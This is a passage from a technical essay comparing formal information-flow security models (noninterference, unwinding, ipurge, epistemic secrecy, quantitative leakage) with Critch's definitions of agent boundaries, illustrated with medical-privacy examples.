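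A faulty program can leak a secret without an attacker's help, but the secret still has to reach an outsider, so a rule about flows can forbid the leak. Computing a wrong sum involves no forbidden flow. Birgisson and colleagues credit Sabelfeld and Myers with observing that a system can damage integrity without any outside interaction, just by computing incorrectly. Birgisson and colleagues also note that conditions relating a program's starting data to its final data, such as a requirement that the total of two accounts stay constant, can't express the rule against untrusted influence. A complete integrity policy therefore needs rules about both flows and correctness.

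Another difference is that people can often repair damaged data. If a phone line transmits "operate" or "wait" correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, the surgeon can send the message three times and the patient can go with the majority. By Clarkson and Schneider's formula, this raises her chance of getting the right message to 97.2%. Nothing similar will make the employer forget the diagnosis. But the difference is one of degree, since a hospital can make a leaked password useless by changing it and can't undo an operation on the wrong kidney.

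Inputs can also be checked on arrival. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that accepts a number from anyone, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and only then marks the result as trusted. Similarly, the practice can add up a stranger's bill itself, because whether the sum is right doesn't depend on who sent it. Outgoing information is harder to check, because nothing about the number 1,150 shows whether it is secret. But a check on arrival establishes only what it tests, so a bill from an invented supplier can still pass if it adds up.

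Chong also points to some smaller differences. For example, an attacker might learn a secret by listening to the sounds a processor makes, but would probably not achieve much by changing them.

### What the two models say about infiltration

Biba's model allows or forbids an influence according to its source. It forbids knives and poison if they come from someone less trusted than the victim, which fits Critch's definition of infiltration well. But as a model of personal boundaries, strict integrity is too strict about speech, because it also forbids the advertisement, which Critch's definition allows. It is also too permissive about surgery, because it lets the surgeon operate without asking.

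In Clark and Wilson's model, what may enter depends on the procedure that handles it. The hospital could make the patient's consent form a constrained item that only a certified consent procedure may change. To separate duties, someone other than the surgeon would confirm that the patient agreed. The forged letter saying that her tumour is harmless would be an unconstrained item, which she could read. If she then asked to cancel the operation because of the letter, the cancellation procedure would require somebody to check it against the laboratory's records. This check would expose the forgery without restricting what she may read or hear, which makes the model a better starting point than Biba's for protecting a person's decisions.

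The Clark–Wilson model works less well for a patient than for her forms. A hospital can control every change to a form, but it can't ensure that only certified procedures change her mind, and few people would want it to. It also has no equivalent of the bank statement to check whether her decision is valid. If the hospital defined a valid decision as one that agrees with the surgeon, it could certify a consent procedure that accepts "yes" and rejects "no", and that procedure could satisfy all nine of the model's rules.

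## Stating a boundary by its effects: noninterference

The Bell–LaPadula, Biba and Clark–Wilson models all regulate listed acts. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed regulating effects instead. They called one group of users *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. A security policy is then a set of statements about who must not affect whom.

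In one of their examples, a certain user must not learn about a file. If the file did not exist at the start, the system has to keep reporting to that user that it does not exist, whatever other people have since created, written or deleted. Suppose an employer asks a hospital for an employee's cancer file and gets the answer "access denied". The employer has read nothing, so the simple-security property holds. But if the hospital would have answered "no such file" about a healthy employee, "access denied" reveals the illness, and noninterference fails.

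System Z fails too. When it gives the employer the diagnosis the surgeon wrote, the surgeon has affected what the employer sees. Relabelling the files doesn't help, because the policy is about people and what they see.

A policy can also name particular commands. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the commands that change permissions have an effect only when a designated security officer uses them. Such a policy can specify who may change a label, which weak tranquility left open. Goguen and Meseguer also did without the trusted subjects that Bell had exempted from the star property. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to leave part of a system unrestricted when a designer could state exactly how that part may affect the rest. For example, a hospital could require that the surgeon's actions affect the employer only through a command that sends dates of absence.

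Goguen and Meseguer say the approach applies to entirely manual systems as well as to computers, which makes it a candidate for boundaries around people. But it covers only what users learn from the system itself. If the insurer's clerk mentions the diagnosis over lunch, the policy doesn't cover the disclosure unless the model includes that conversation. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside inference from permitted information, so an employer who is allowed to know that the patient will be away for six weeks may guess that she is seriously ill without violating the policy.

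### The machine and the purge

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated the definition in a compact notation. A *machine* has a set of states, including an initial state s₀, and a set of actions. Three functions describe how it behaves:

- step(s, a) is the next state when someone performs action a in state s.
- output(s, a) is what that person gets back.
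- run(s, α) is the state that results from performing a whole sequence of actions, α, starting in s.

Each action a belongs to a domain, dom(a). The policy is a relation between domains, in which u ⇝ v means u may interfere with v. Every domain may interfere with itself.

To find out whether one domain has affected another, Rushby compares what happened with what would have happened if the first domain had done nothing. The function purge(α, v) deletes from the sequence α every action whose domain may not interfere with v, and keeps the others in order. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a:

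output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

Rushby describes action a as an experiment by which the domain that performs it, dom(a), tries to learn something about α. In a secure machine, the experiment has the same result whether or not the deleted actions took place.

### A machine with two bits

A small machine with two bits, h and l, both starting at 0, illustrates the definition. The hidden domain has one action, flip-h, which changes h from 0 to 1 or back. The outside domain has two actions: flip-l, which changes l in the same way, and read, which returns the value of l. The flips return nothing. The outside domain is allowed to interfere with the hidden domain, but not vice versa.

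This machine is secure. A reading gives 1 if the outside domain has flipped l an odd number of times, and 0 otherwise. The purge deletes only flips of h, so it can't change the reading.

The machine is not secure if we replace flip-l with an action called copy, which sets l to the value of h (l := h). If the hidden domain flips h and the outside domain then copies it, a reading gives 1. The purge deletes the flip, so h is still 0 when the outside domain copies it, and the reading gives 0.

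| Machine | Actions before the reading | After the purge | Reading without purge | Reading with purge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With flip-l | flip-h, flip-l, flip-h | flip-l | 1 | 1 |
| With copy | copy, flip-h | copy | 0 | 0 |
| With copy | flip-h, copy | copy | 1 | 0 |

The copying machine has three actions, so there are nine sequences of two actions, and only flip-h followed by copy reveals the fault. Every sequence of one action passes, so the definition has to cover sequences of every length.

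The simple-security property would also have forbidden the copy, because the outside domain reads h. It would still forbid the copy if the action set l back to 0 before finishing, even though every reading of l would then give 0, making the machine secure. Similarly, the star property stopped the patient from chatting about the weather once she had read her diagnosis. A policy that the diagnosis must not interfere with her colleague lets her chat as long as she would say the same things in the same way whatever the diagnosis was, so she would break it if worry made her curt.

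### Checking one action at a time

Nobody can test every sequence, because there are infinitely many. The *unwinding theorem*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in a later paper, replaces them with conditions on single actions. To use Rushby's version, one first decides for each domain u which states look alike to u. This has to be an equivalence relation, so if r looks like s and s looks like t, then r must look like t. The machine is secure if three conditions hold:

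- **Output consistency:** if two states look alike to the domain performing an action, the action returns the same output in both.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look alike to u, they still look alike to u after the same action in both.
- **Local respect for the policy:** if a domain may not interfere with u, its actions lead only to states that look to u like the state before.

We can see why these conditions are enough by comparing two copies of the machine, one that performs the full sequence and one that performs the purged sequence. Both start in s₀, so at first they look alike to u.

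1. If the purge has kept the next action, both copies perform it. They still look alike because of step consistency.
2. If the purge has deleted the next action, only the first copy performs it. By local respect, its new state looks to u like its old state, which looked like the state of the second copy. The two copies therefore still look alike.
3. At the end of the sequence, u performs an action on each copy. The results are the same because of output consistency.

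In the flipping machine, let two states look alike to the outside domain if they have the same l. Flipping h doesn't affect l, flipping l changes it the same way in any two states that look alike, and reading returns l, so all three conditions hold for the outside domain. They also hold for the hidden domain if no two different states look alike to it, since every domain may interfere with it.

In the copying machine, this choice breaks step consistency. Two states with l = 0 look alike to the outside domain even if their values of h differ, but a copy then sets l to 0 in one and 1 in the other, so they no longer look alike. Treating states with different values of h as different to the outside domain would avoid this problem but break local respect, because flipping h would then change how the state looks to that domain. No other choice works either. Rushby also proved the converse, that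 for every secure machine, some choice of which states look alike satisfies all three conditions.

Rushby used the theorem to explain what was missing from the Bell–LaPadula model. The model never defined what reading and writing do, so a designer could swap the two words and still satisfy it. It also did not treat its access tables as objects, so information could flow through them. Two of the rules for the Multics operating system allowed this. Rushby proved that the simple-security and star properties guarantee noninterference if the labels and access tables never change and every action uses and alters only what the access rules permit.

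He also showed that labels of the Bell–LaPadula kind can express any transitive policy, meaning one in which u ⇝ w whenever u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w. For these policies, noninterference adds no new restrictions on who may affect whom, but it defines how a system must behave for its labels to be correct. Critch's boundary is not transitive, since V may affect E through A but not directly, and such policies need a different definition of noninterference.

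### The same machine under Critch's measure

Critch's formula for exfiltration can give a different verdict on the copying machine. Let h be V and l be E. A and P drop out, because this agent has no separate actions or perceptions. For one time step, the formula becomes:

Exfiltration = I(l′; h | l)

The result depends on the assumed histories, as it did with the sedative in the poker player's drink. Here, it depends on how often the hidden domain flips h. Suppose that in each time step the outside domain copies h, and then the hidden domain either flips h or leaves it unchanged.

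| How the hidden domain behaves | Noninterference | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| It never flips h | Fails | 0 in every step |
| It tosses a fair coin in every step to decide whether to flip h | Fails | 1 bit in every step after the first |
| It tosses a fair coin in the first step and then leaves h alone | Fails | 1 bit in the second step, 0 in all others |

If the hidden domain never flips h, h is 0 in every history, and an observer learns nothing by looking at it. If a fair coin toss determines at every step whether h is flipped, h is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after the first toss, and the current l doesn't indicate which. The next l will equal h, so looking at h provides one bit of information. If the coin is tossed only once, the first copy of h to l after the toss reveals h, and later copies add nothing because l already equals h.

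Noninterference fails every time because it covers every sequence of actions the machine allows, including flip-h followed by copy, whether or not anyone performs it. Exfiltration covers only the histories that someone has judged possible, weighted by their probability. Suppose an employer secretly installs a program that forwards any new entry in a worker's medical file. If the assumed histories contain no new entries, exfiltration is zero and the program looks harmless, but noninterference fails as soon as the program is installed. Noninterference is therefore the safer choice for a rule meant to hold in situations nobody foresaw.

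A measure in bits can distinguish a small leak from a large one, which noninterference can't. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) compares two programs that handle a two-bit password. One prints the password, and the other outputs only whether a guess is right. Both violate noninterference, but if the four possible passwords are equally likely, the first leaks 2 bits and the second about 0.81. The second figure is an average, since a wrong guess, which happens three times out of four, reveals about 0.42 bits, while a right guess reveals both bits.

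Yasuoka and Terauchi call a program noninterfering if changing the secret input never changes the public output. They show that a deterministic program that always finishes leaks zero bits exactly when it is noninterfering, provided that every combination of secret and public inputs has a probability above zero. The history in which h is always 0 doesn't meet this condition.

One can also avoid choosing a distribution by taking the largest leak that any distribution would produce, called the *channel capacity*. The capacity of l := h is one bit, no matter how rarely anyone flips h. Someone who wants to keep Critch's formula but doesn't trust the assumed histories could therefore maximise it over everything that might happen inside the agent.

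### From noninterference to zero exfiltration

Exfiltration can be zero when noninterference fails and above zero when noninterference holds. Neither Critch nor Rushby compares the two definitions, but the conditions under which one implies the other follow from the formulas.

In the flipping machine, the next l depends on the present l and on whether the outside domain flips it. Critch's formula conditions on the present l but not on the outside domain's next action. Suppose the person at the outside terminal can see h through a window and flips l exactly when h is 1. The machine itself is still secure, because readings depend only on the flips of l. But if h is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the present l is, the next l reveals h to anyone who knows the present l, so exfiltration is one bit.

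The extra assumption is therefore that, given the present state of the boundary and the environment, knowing the inside of the agent does not help predict what the outside domain will do next or whether it will get a turn. The window violates this assumption. It is also one of the ways of learning things "outside the system" that Goguen and Meseguer did not attempt to describe. Unlike noninterference, which is a property of the machine alone, exfiltration also depends on everyone who uses the machine.

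The environment in Critch's formula also has to match what the outside domain can observe. There are two ways this could go wrong:

- The hidden domain might write h in a place that counts as part of E but that nobody outside can ever read. Noninterference holds, because no output changes, but exfiltration can be above zero.
- Someone outside might store a number in V, forget it and fetch it back later. Noninterference holds, because the hidden domain did nothing. But E no longer contained the number, so looking at V helps predict what that person will learn, and Critch's formula counts this as exfiltration.

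The second case seems to show a flaw in the measure, at least for privacy, because the patient reveals nothing about herself by returning a neighbour's spare key. It also suggests that information measures are a poor guide to who caused what. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* developed a security model based on information flow and concluded that treating causal factors properly in such a framework was "very tricky".

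### Physical agents and tolerance

Rushby's purge compares what an agent did with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A program can do nothing for an hour, but the patient can't, because she breathes, warms the room and shifts in her chair. The only way to get that comparison for her would be to remove her from the room, and people would notice that she was gone.

The purge also does not cover facts that nobody's action brought about. If the patient's tumour is part of the initial state, no action by her domain produced it, so the purge has nothing to delete, and a machine that printed the diagnosis for her employer would pass the test.

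Comparing two secrets avoids both difficulties. Chong traces the idea to Cohen, who in 1976 defined an output as depending on an input if two runs that differ only in that input can give different outputs. For the patient, the requirement is that her employer would see the same things whatever her diagnosis or thoughts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies the same sort of comparison to AI agents. It counts two conversations as indistinguishable to an observer if they are identical or if their labels hide both from that observer.

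But no person could meet this requirement exactly. A frightened patient breathes a little faster than a calm one, which moves the air differently. The E of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* includes every molecule of that air, because it is not a simplified description. If the outside domain could observe all of E, every living person would violate noninterference all the time. A usable rule needs some tolerance, which could be added in several places.

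One option is to limit what the outside domain can observe. Chong defines a *view* as a function that takes a system's history and returns what a particular attacker can see. A colleague's view of the patient might include her face and voice but not her pulse, and the temperature of her office only to the nearest degree. Some differences remain after rounding, though. If the patient's fear warms the room from 20.49 to 20.51 degrees, the rounded reading changes from 20 to 21. The view also has to change as technology does, since a colleague with a thermal camera can see more.

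Another option is to keep the detailed view and allow small differences in it. *Data-Driven Debugging for Functional Side Channels* (2018) does this for a program's running time, because timing measurements are noisy. The program passes if, for each public input, its running times with any two secrets differ by at most a chosen tolerance ε.

Small differences can add up, however. The proof of the unwinding theorem relied on "looks alike" being an equivalence relation, and "differs by at most ε" is not one. A hundred deleted actions, each within the tolerance ε, can together move the state by 100ε. Anyone who checks actions one at a time therefore also has to limit the total change.

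For a noisy system, comparing probabilities makes more sense. *Probabilistic noninterference* requires that the probability of each public output be the same whatever the secret is. Chong's example shows why it isn't enough for the same outputs to be possible. A program picks a number from 0 to 999 at random. If the number is 0, the program outputs a random bit, and otherwise it outputs the last bit of the secret. Either output is possible whatever the secret is, but the output matches the secret's last bit 99.95% of the time. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes how an observer can discover such a pattern by repeating the same input and counting how often each output appears.

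A tolerance on probabilities could serve as a boundary rule for a person. Suppose the patient sits silently through a meeting. Under the rule, the probability of anything a colleague could observe without instruments may differ by at most one percentage point between any two thoughts she might have. A colleague who initially considered two thoughts equally likely could then guess the right one at most 50.5% of the time.

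The rule also has to specify how long it applies and limit what a colleague could learn over that whole period. Suppose one of the two thoughts has a 1% chance of making her wince in any given meeting, and the other never does. Each meeting on its own satisfies the rule. But if the first thought is on her mind through a hundred meetings, and her winces are independent of one another, there is a 63% chance that she winces at least once. If the same thought stays with her throughout, a colleague watching for a wince can then guess which thought it is correctly about 82% of the time.

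Another option is to limit the number of bits revealed, which is close to what Critch meant when he called his boundaries approximate. The password example shows the risk, because the average of 0.81 bits includes the lucky guess that reveals everything. A limit on probabilities is easier to explain to the person it protects, because it translates directly into how often an outsider could guess her secret. None of the definitions determines how large the tolerance should be. One percentage point may be acceptable for a passing thought but far too much for a diagnosis that could get her fired.

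## Stating a boundary by what an outsider can know

Noninterference concerns whether one party's actions change what another observes. With a secret such as a diagnosis, people usually care more about whether an observer can work it out. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2008) defines an agent as maintaining secrecy from an observer if the observer can never rule out any state the agent could be in or anything it could have done. The definition also covers systems that behave unpredictably, whereas Goguen and Meseguer's machines were deterministic.

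### Runs, local states and knowledge

The definition uses a framework called *runs and systems*. At each moment every agent has a *local state*, which contains all the information it can access, such as what it has seen and perhaps a clock reading. The *global state* consists of all the agents' local states plus anything else that matters. A *run* gives the global state at every moment of one possible history, and a *system* is the set of all runs that could happen. A *point* (r, m) is time m in run r.

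Let K(i, r, m) be the set of points at which agent i has the same local state as at (r, m). These are the points that i can't tell apart from (r, m). Agent i *knows* a fact at (r, m) if the fact is true at every point in K(i, r, m).

Suppose a worker's Tuesday could go three ways: she has a hospital scan, she sees her dentist, or she is at her desk. Her employer sees an empty desk. The employer knows that she has an appointment, because that is true in both remaining runs, but doesn't know that it is a scan. If her dentist never works on Tuesdays, the dentist run is not in the system, and the employer does know that it is a scan.

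Agent j maintains *total secrecy* from agent i if, for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′):

K(i, r, m) ∩ K(j, r′, m′) ≠ ∅

This means that everything i could ever see is compatible with every local state j could ever have. The worker fails this test as soon as her employer notices her empty desk, because the employer can then rule out that she is sitting there.

### Secrecy about chosen facts

Halpern and O'Neill consider total secrecy too strong for almost any imaginable system. A more practical requirement, *total f-secrecy*, protects only some function f of the agent's local state. The observer must always consider every value of f possible. If f is the worker's diagnosis, her employer may know that she is away as long as the employer still considers every diagnosis possible.

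A patient who hasn't heard about her tumour has no information about it in her local state. The framework can still treat the tumour as a secret, because any function of the global state can serve as an extra agent's local state. This definition can handle a tumour that nobody's action caused, which the purge couldn't.

Often only one answer to a question needs to be hidden. *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Tadros, 2010) gives the example of keeping a patient's cancer diagnosis confidential. An observer must never know that the patient has cancer but may know that he doesn't, so a patient without cancer is free to say so.

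Biskup and Tadros developed this version for controlled query evaluation. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes this as protecting sensitive information by filtering the answers to users' queries. The filter can keep a log of what it has revealed, and it refuses to answer or lies when a true answer would reveal a secret. If the filter refused only when the patient had cancer, anyone who knew how it worked could infer the cancer from a refusal, so it has to refuse for some healthy patients too.

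### Observers with and without clocks

In a *synchronous* system every agent always knows the time. Total secrecy is therefore impossible, because at noon an observer can rule out any state that occurs only at midnight. *Synchronous secrecy* compares only points at the same time, so it requires K(i, r, m) ∩ K(j, r′, m) ≠ ∅ for all runs r and r′ and every time m. In an *asynchronous* system, agents may notice events without knowing how much time has passed between them.

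Suppose a clinic appointment takes ten minutes if the news is good and an hour if it is bad. A colleague who sees the patient go in and come out can work out the news, but only with a clock. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) uses a synchronous model because it captures timing attacks, which most earlier work on checking such properties had left out. People have watches, so a rule that protects a person should use the synchronous model.

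Synchronous secrecy covers only the agent's present state, so an observer could learn something about her past that she has forgotten. Halpern and O'Neill proved that this can't happen if both she and the observer remember everything. They recommend proving secrecy on that assumption instead of trusting observers to forget.

### Four older definitions

Halpern and O'Neill's definition brings together several earlier attempts to define security for nondeterministic systems. In the table, the insider is the party with secrets, and a history is everything someone has entered into the system or received from it.

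| Definition | What must be compatible with anything the outsider could see | Case that motivated it |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeducibility (Sutherland) | Any value of the protected information | An outsider who combines what he sees with what he knows about the system |
| Separability (McLean) | Any history of the insider | Users who should have as little to do with each other as if they had separate machines |
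| Generalized noninterference (McCullough) | Anything the insider could have entered | A system that can respond differently to the same inputs |
| Nondeducibility on strategies (Wittbold and Johnson) | Any strategy the insider could be following | A dishonest insider who uses a system's randomness to send messages |

Nondeducibility is symmetric. If the outsider can deduce nothing about the insider's information, the insider can deduce nothing about the outsider's. McLean objected that it therefore describes information sharing rather than information flow, and doesn't distinguish a permitted flow to the insider from a forbidden flow to the outsider. Halpern and O'Neill answer that the symmetry causes no trouble when a policy protects a chosen fact. For example, a patient can read all of an employer's announcements while the employer remains unable to deduce her diagnosis.

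Separability does cut the patient off. It rules out an email from her employer reaching her, because her history would then be incompatible with one in which the employer sent nothing. McLean, who introduced separability in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994), called it close to ideal but acknowledged that it suits only systems in which outsiders' actions can't affect insiders.

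Generalized noninterference allows the email because it protects only what she enters. That makes it too weak to protect her diagnosis. Suppose a hospital website shows her the diagnosis and mistakenly shows it to her employer too. The employer's screen is compatible with anything she might have typed, so generalized noninterference holds. Separability fails, because a screen showing "tumour" rules out her having received a clean result.

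### Influence without knowledge

Suppose an employer surveys its workers about serious illness. A worker's true answer s is 1 if she is ill and 0 if she is not. A computer generates a random bit r, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and sends the employer only the *exclusive-or* of s and r, written s ⊕ r, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| True answer s | Random bit r | What the employer sees |
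|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For either value of r, changing the true answer changes what the employer sees. The machine therefore violates noninterference if r is part of its initial state. But the employer doesn't see r. A report of 1 could come from an ill worker with r = 0 or a healthy one with r = 1. If the employer initially thought she was ill with probability p, then after seeing a 1:

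P(ill | 1) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p

The same is true after a 0, so the employer has learned nothing.

Critch's formula can give a different result. Suppose the true answer, V, is equally likely to take either value. If r is already in E before the computer sends its report, exfiltration is one bit, because an observer who knew all of E could work out the answer. The employer doesn't know all of E, so the knowledge-based definition seems the better guide for privacy.

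The employer must not see more than one report made with the same random bit. Suppose the computer reuses r for a second question, such as whether the worker has been with the company for more than five years. The employer already knows the true answer to that question, so it can work out r and then whether she is ill.

An outsider can also know something about an agent without being influenced by it. In an example adapted from McLean, a visitor to a hospital picks a locker, and a patient then has to pick a different one. The visitor knows one locker that the patient doesn't have, although nothing the patient did has affected what the visitor sees. Secrecy fails here unless the policy permits the visitor to rule out that locker, and Halpern and O'Neill's framework allows such policies.

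### An insider who sees the random bit

Wittbold and Johnson (1990), in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems*, used the exclusive-or to show that protecting an insider's inputs is not enough. In their program, as O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong describe it in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, the insider sees the random bit r before entering a bit y, and the outsider then sees r ⊕ y. The outsider can't tell what y was, so generalized noninterference holds. But an insider who wants to send a bit z can enter y = z ⊕ r, and the outsider then sees:

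r ⊕ (z ⊕ r) = z

If the survey worked like this, a dishonest app that filled it in for the worker could send her employer anything stored on her phone, one bit at a time. A rule about inputs can't prevent this, because z is never an input.

Wittbold and Johnson therefore protected the insider's *strategy*, the rule by which she chooses each input from what she has seen and done. Their program doesn't protect it, because an outsider who sees a 0 can rule out the strategy of always sending a 1. Clark and Hunt, in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, showed that the definition doesn't need strategies when the program is deterministic.

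### Why possibility is not enough

The four older definitions consider only whether something is possible, not how likely it is. Suppose the survey's random bit is biased, so that r is 0 with probability 0.9. Either answer is still possible whatever the employer sees, so the true answer still counts as secret. But if the employer initially considered the two answers equally likely, then after seeing a 1:

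P(ill | 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If only one worker in a hundred is ill, the result is much lower:

P(ill | 1) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

Even so, the worker now looks about eight times as likely to be ill as before.

Halpern and O'Neill's example resembles Chong's program that nearly always outputs the last bit of a secret. In it, a system sends Bob's word straight to Alice's screen, except that a cosmic ray occasionally replaces it with a random word. Alice can never rule out any word, but she can be almost sure that the word she sees is Bob's.

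*Probabilistic secrecy* requires that nothing the observer sees change the probability he assigns to any possible secret. Checking this directly requires knowing how likely each secret was beforehand, which is often unrealistic. Halpern and O'Neill point out that a teenager and an adult wouldn't choose the same words with the same probabilities.

They avoid the problem by looking at the evidence an observation provides. The observer gets no evidence about a secret if each observation is equally likely whatever the secret is. With the biased bit, an ill worker produces a 1 with probability 0.9 and a healthy worker with probability 0.1, so a 1 is nine-to-one evidence of illness, however common illness is. A policy writer could limit this ratio without estimating how many workers are ill.

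This test also removes most of the conflict between tests of knowledge and tests of influence. Halpern and O'Neill proved that an outsider gets no evidence about an insider's strategy exactly when the system satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. The fair survey passes both kinds of test if r is treated as random, because the worker's answer doesn't affect the probability of either report.

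### How well the definition fits agents

Goguen and Meseguer set aside inference from permitted information, but a definition based on knowledge includes it. Suppose an employer is allowed to know that a patient will be away for six weeks, but not that she has a tumour. If several operations could explain the absence, the tumour may remain secret. If public information shows that only tumour patients at her hospital take six weeks off, the employer can infer the diagnosis from the dates. Whoever writes the policy would have to release less precise dates or accept the disclosure.

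The definition also counts the clerk's remark over lunch as a breach, provided that the system includes runs in which clerks gossip.

The difficulty is deciding what each observer already knows. Biskup and Tadros include the user's assumed prior knowledge in the local state, but someone has to decide what to assume. If the employer's brother saw the patient on the cancer ward and told the employer, a policy that assumed the employer hadn't heard may have protected nothing.

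The definition also assumes that observers know everything that follows logically from what they have seen. An employer who intercepts an encrypted diagnosis may count as knowing it, even if breaking the code would take centuries. Halpern and O'Neill suggest replacing knowledge with what an observer could actually compute. But the original, stricter assumption may be safer for a rule meant to restrain very capable AI systems, because it is hard to predict which inferences they will manage.

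Infiltration is a bigger gap, because a sedative in someone's drink harms them whether or not anybody learns anything. McLean's 1994 paper mentions a corresponding requirement for integrity, that anything a trusted user could see must be compatible with anything an untrusted user could enter. But the exclusive-or defeats that too. Suppose a patient has a brain implant that reverses her yes-or-no decisions whenever a stranger sends it a signal. If she was equally likely to decide either way, her final decision is too, with or without the signal. Her final decision is therefore statistically independent of the signal, which satisfies even a probabilistic version of the requirement, although every signal reverses a decision. Critch's formula does detect this, because it takes into account her original decision. If the stranger sends the signal half the time, infiltration is one bit.

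## Allowing influence only through an intermediary

A patient may want her medical records to reach her insurer, but only through her surgeon's office. Noninterference, as defined so far, can't express this kind of rule. Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a public network. A component called Red receives plaintext messages and sends the body of each one through an encryption unit, Crypto. The header goes through a separate unit, Bypass, because the network has to read it to deliver the message. A fourth component, Black, puts the two parts together and sends them out.

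The policy is that Red may affect Black only through Crypto or Bypass. Rushby calls such rules *channel control*. This one has four arrows:

Red ⇝ Crypto, Red ⇝ Bypass, Crypto ⇝ Black, Bypass ⇝ Black

There is no arrow from Red to Black, so the policy is intransitive. The purge deletes all of Red's actions from the sequence that determines what Black should see, so Black would have to behave the same whether or not any message had arrived, and an encryptor that passed this test would be useless. Adding an arrow from Red to Black would fix that, but Red could then send plaintext straight to the network. Goguen and Meseguer suggested in 1982 that noninterference could express channel control, but recognised in their next paper that their method didn't work.

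### Keeping the actions that an intermediary followed

Rushby credits the first satisfactory repair to the security researchers Haigh and Young. They realised that an action by Red is allowed to affect Black if Crypto or Bypass acts afterwards, but not otherwise.

Rushby made this precise with a function called *sources*, which collects the domains whose actions could have reached an observer u by a permitted route. It works backwards from the end of a sequence:

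1. Start with a set containing only u.
2. Take the last action that has not yet come up. If its domain may interfere with any domain in the set, add its domain to the set and keep the action. Otherwise, delete the action.
3. Repeat until no actions remain.

The actions that remain form the *intransitive purge*, or ipurge. Suppose Red accepts a first message, Crypto encrypts what it has, and Red accepts a second message. With Black as the observer, the steps are:

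| Action, starting from the last | Set before | May its domain interfere with the set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red accepts message 2 | {Black} | No | Deleted |
| Crypto encrypts | {Black} | Yes, with Black | Kept |
| Red accepts message 1 | {Black, Crypto} | Yes, with Crypto | Kept |

What Black sends may therefore depend on the first message but not on the second, which Crypto has not yet handled. The original purge would have deleted both messages. The definition of security otherwise stays the same, with ipurge replacing purge, and Rushby proved that the two versions agree whenever the policy is transitive. Researchers still use the repaired version. For example, *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines security with the same two functions.

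### An agent's boundary as a channel-control policy

Critch's definition of a boundary can be written as a policy of this kind. Neither he nor Rushby makes the connection, but it follows from the formulas. Zero infiltration rules out arrows from E to V and from E to A, and zero exfiltration rules out arrows from V to P and from V to E. The formulas allow all the other arrows:

| From | To E | To P | To V | To A |
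|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (environment) | – | Yes | No | No |
| P (perceptions) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| V (inside) | No | No | – | Yes |
| A (actions) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

The arrow from P to A covers reflexes, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove before thinking about it. The policy is intransitive because E may affect P and P may affect V, but E may not affect V directly. For influence from E to V, P has the role that Crypto and Bypass have in the encryption controller. For influence from V to E, A has that role.

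This explains why secrecy labels didn't work well for the patient. The permitted arrows include a loop, E ⇝ P ⇝ V ⇝ A ⇝ E. In a label scheme, information may flow only to a label that dominates its own, so all four parts would need the same label. But parts with the same label may affect one another freely, so the scheme would also allow E to affect V directly. Bell–LaPadula labels therefore can't express Critch's boundary, however many levels and compartments there are.

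### Two sets of one-step conditions

Rushby also adapted the unwinding theorem to intransitive policies. Output consistency and local respect for the policy stay the same, but step consistency has to change. In its original form, it requires two states that look alike to Black to still look alike to Black after any action. Crypto can break this rule when it passes a message to Black, because it may hold different messages in the two states.

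*Weak step consistency* applies only to states that look the same to both Black and the domain performing the action, here Crypto. What Black sees next can then depend only on what Black and Crypto can see now.

Critch's conditions are similar in that what happens next to one part may depend only on that part and on the parts with an arrow to it. For example, if infiltration is zero, the next V and A depend only on the present V, A and P. Besides the differences between measuring bits and testing every sequence, two other differences matter here.

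One difference is that only one domain acts at a time in Rushby's machine, whereas Critch lets all four parts change in the same step. This leaves a gap in his definition. Suppose a pump implanted in a patient picks a random dose, releases it into her blood and reports it to the manufacturer, all in one time step. The dose doesn't depend on anything that came before, so the present E doesn't help predict the next V, and the present V doesn't help predict the next E. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore both zero, yet the manufacturer knows how much of the drug is inside her. If the time steps were short enough that the pump chose the dose in one step and reported it in the next, the report would count as exfiltration.

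The other difference is who decides what each part can see. Someone applying Rushby's theorem can choose which states count as looking alike to Crypto, as long as the choice satisfies the theorem's conditions. In Critch's definition, dividing the world into four parts fixes the contents of P.

### An order that no intermediary knew

Haigh and Young's repair allows too much. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) gives an example with two intermediaries, which a medical case can illustrate. A laboratory diagnoses a patient, and a records office may pass the diagnosis on to an insurer. The patient applies for insurance, and a broker may pass the application on to the same insurer. The records office learns nothing about the application, the broker learns nothing about the diagnosis, and neither dates its files.

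There are two possible histories:

- diagnosis, application, release by the records office, release by the broker
- application, diagnosis, release by the records office, release by the broker

The order matters a great deal to the patient, because the insurer may refuse to pay for an illness that she had before she applied. Neither office knows the order, and they couldn't work it out by pooling their files. But an intermediary acted after each event, so ipurge keeps all four actions in their original order. The definition therefore allows the insurer's view to differ between the two histories. The system would still count as secure even if a shared computer numbered all new files in order of creation and showed the insurer the numbers.

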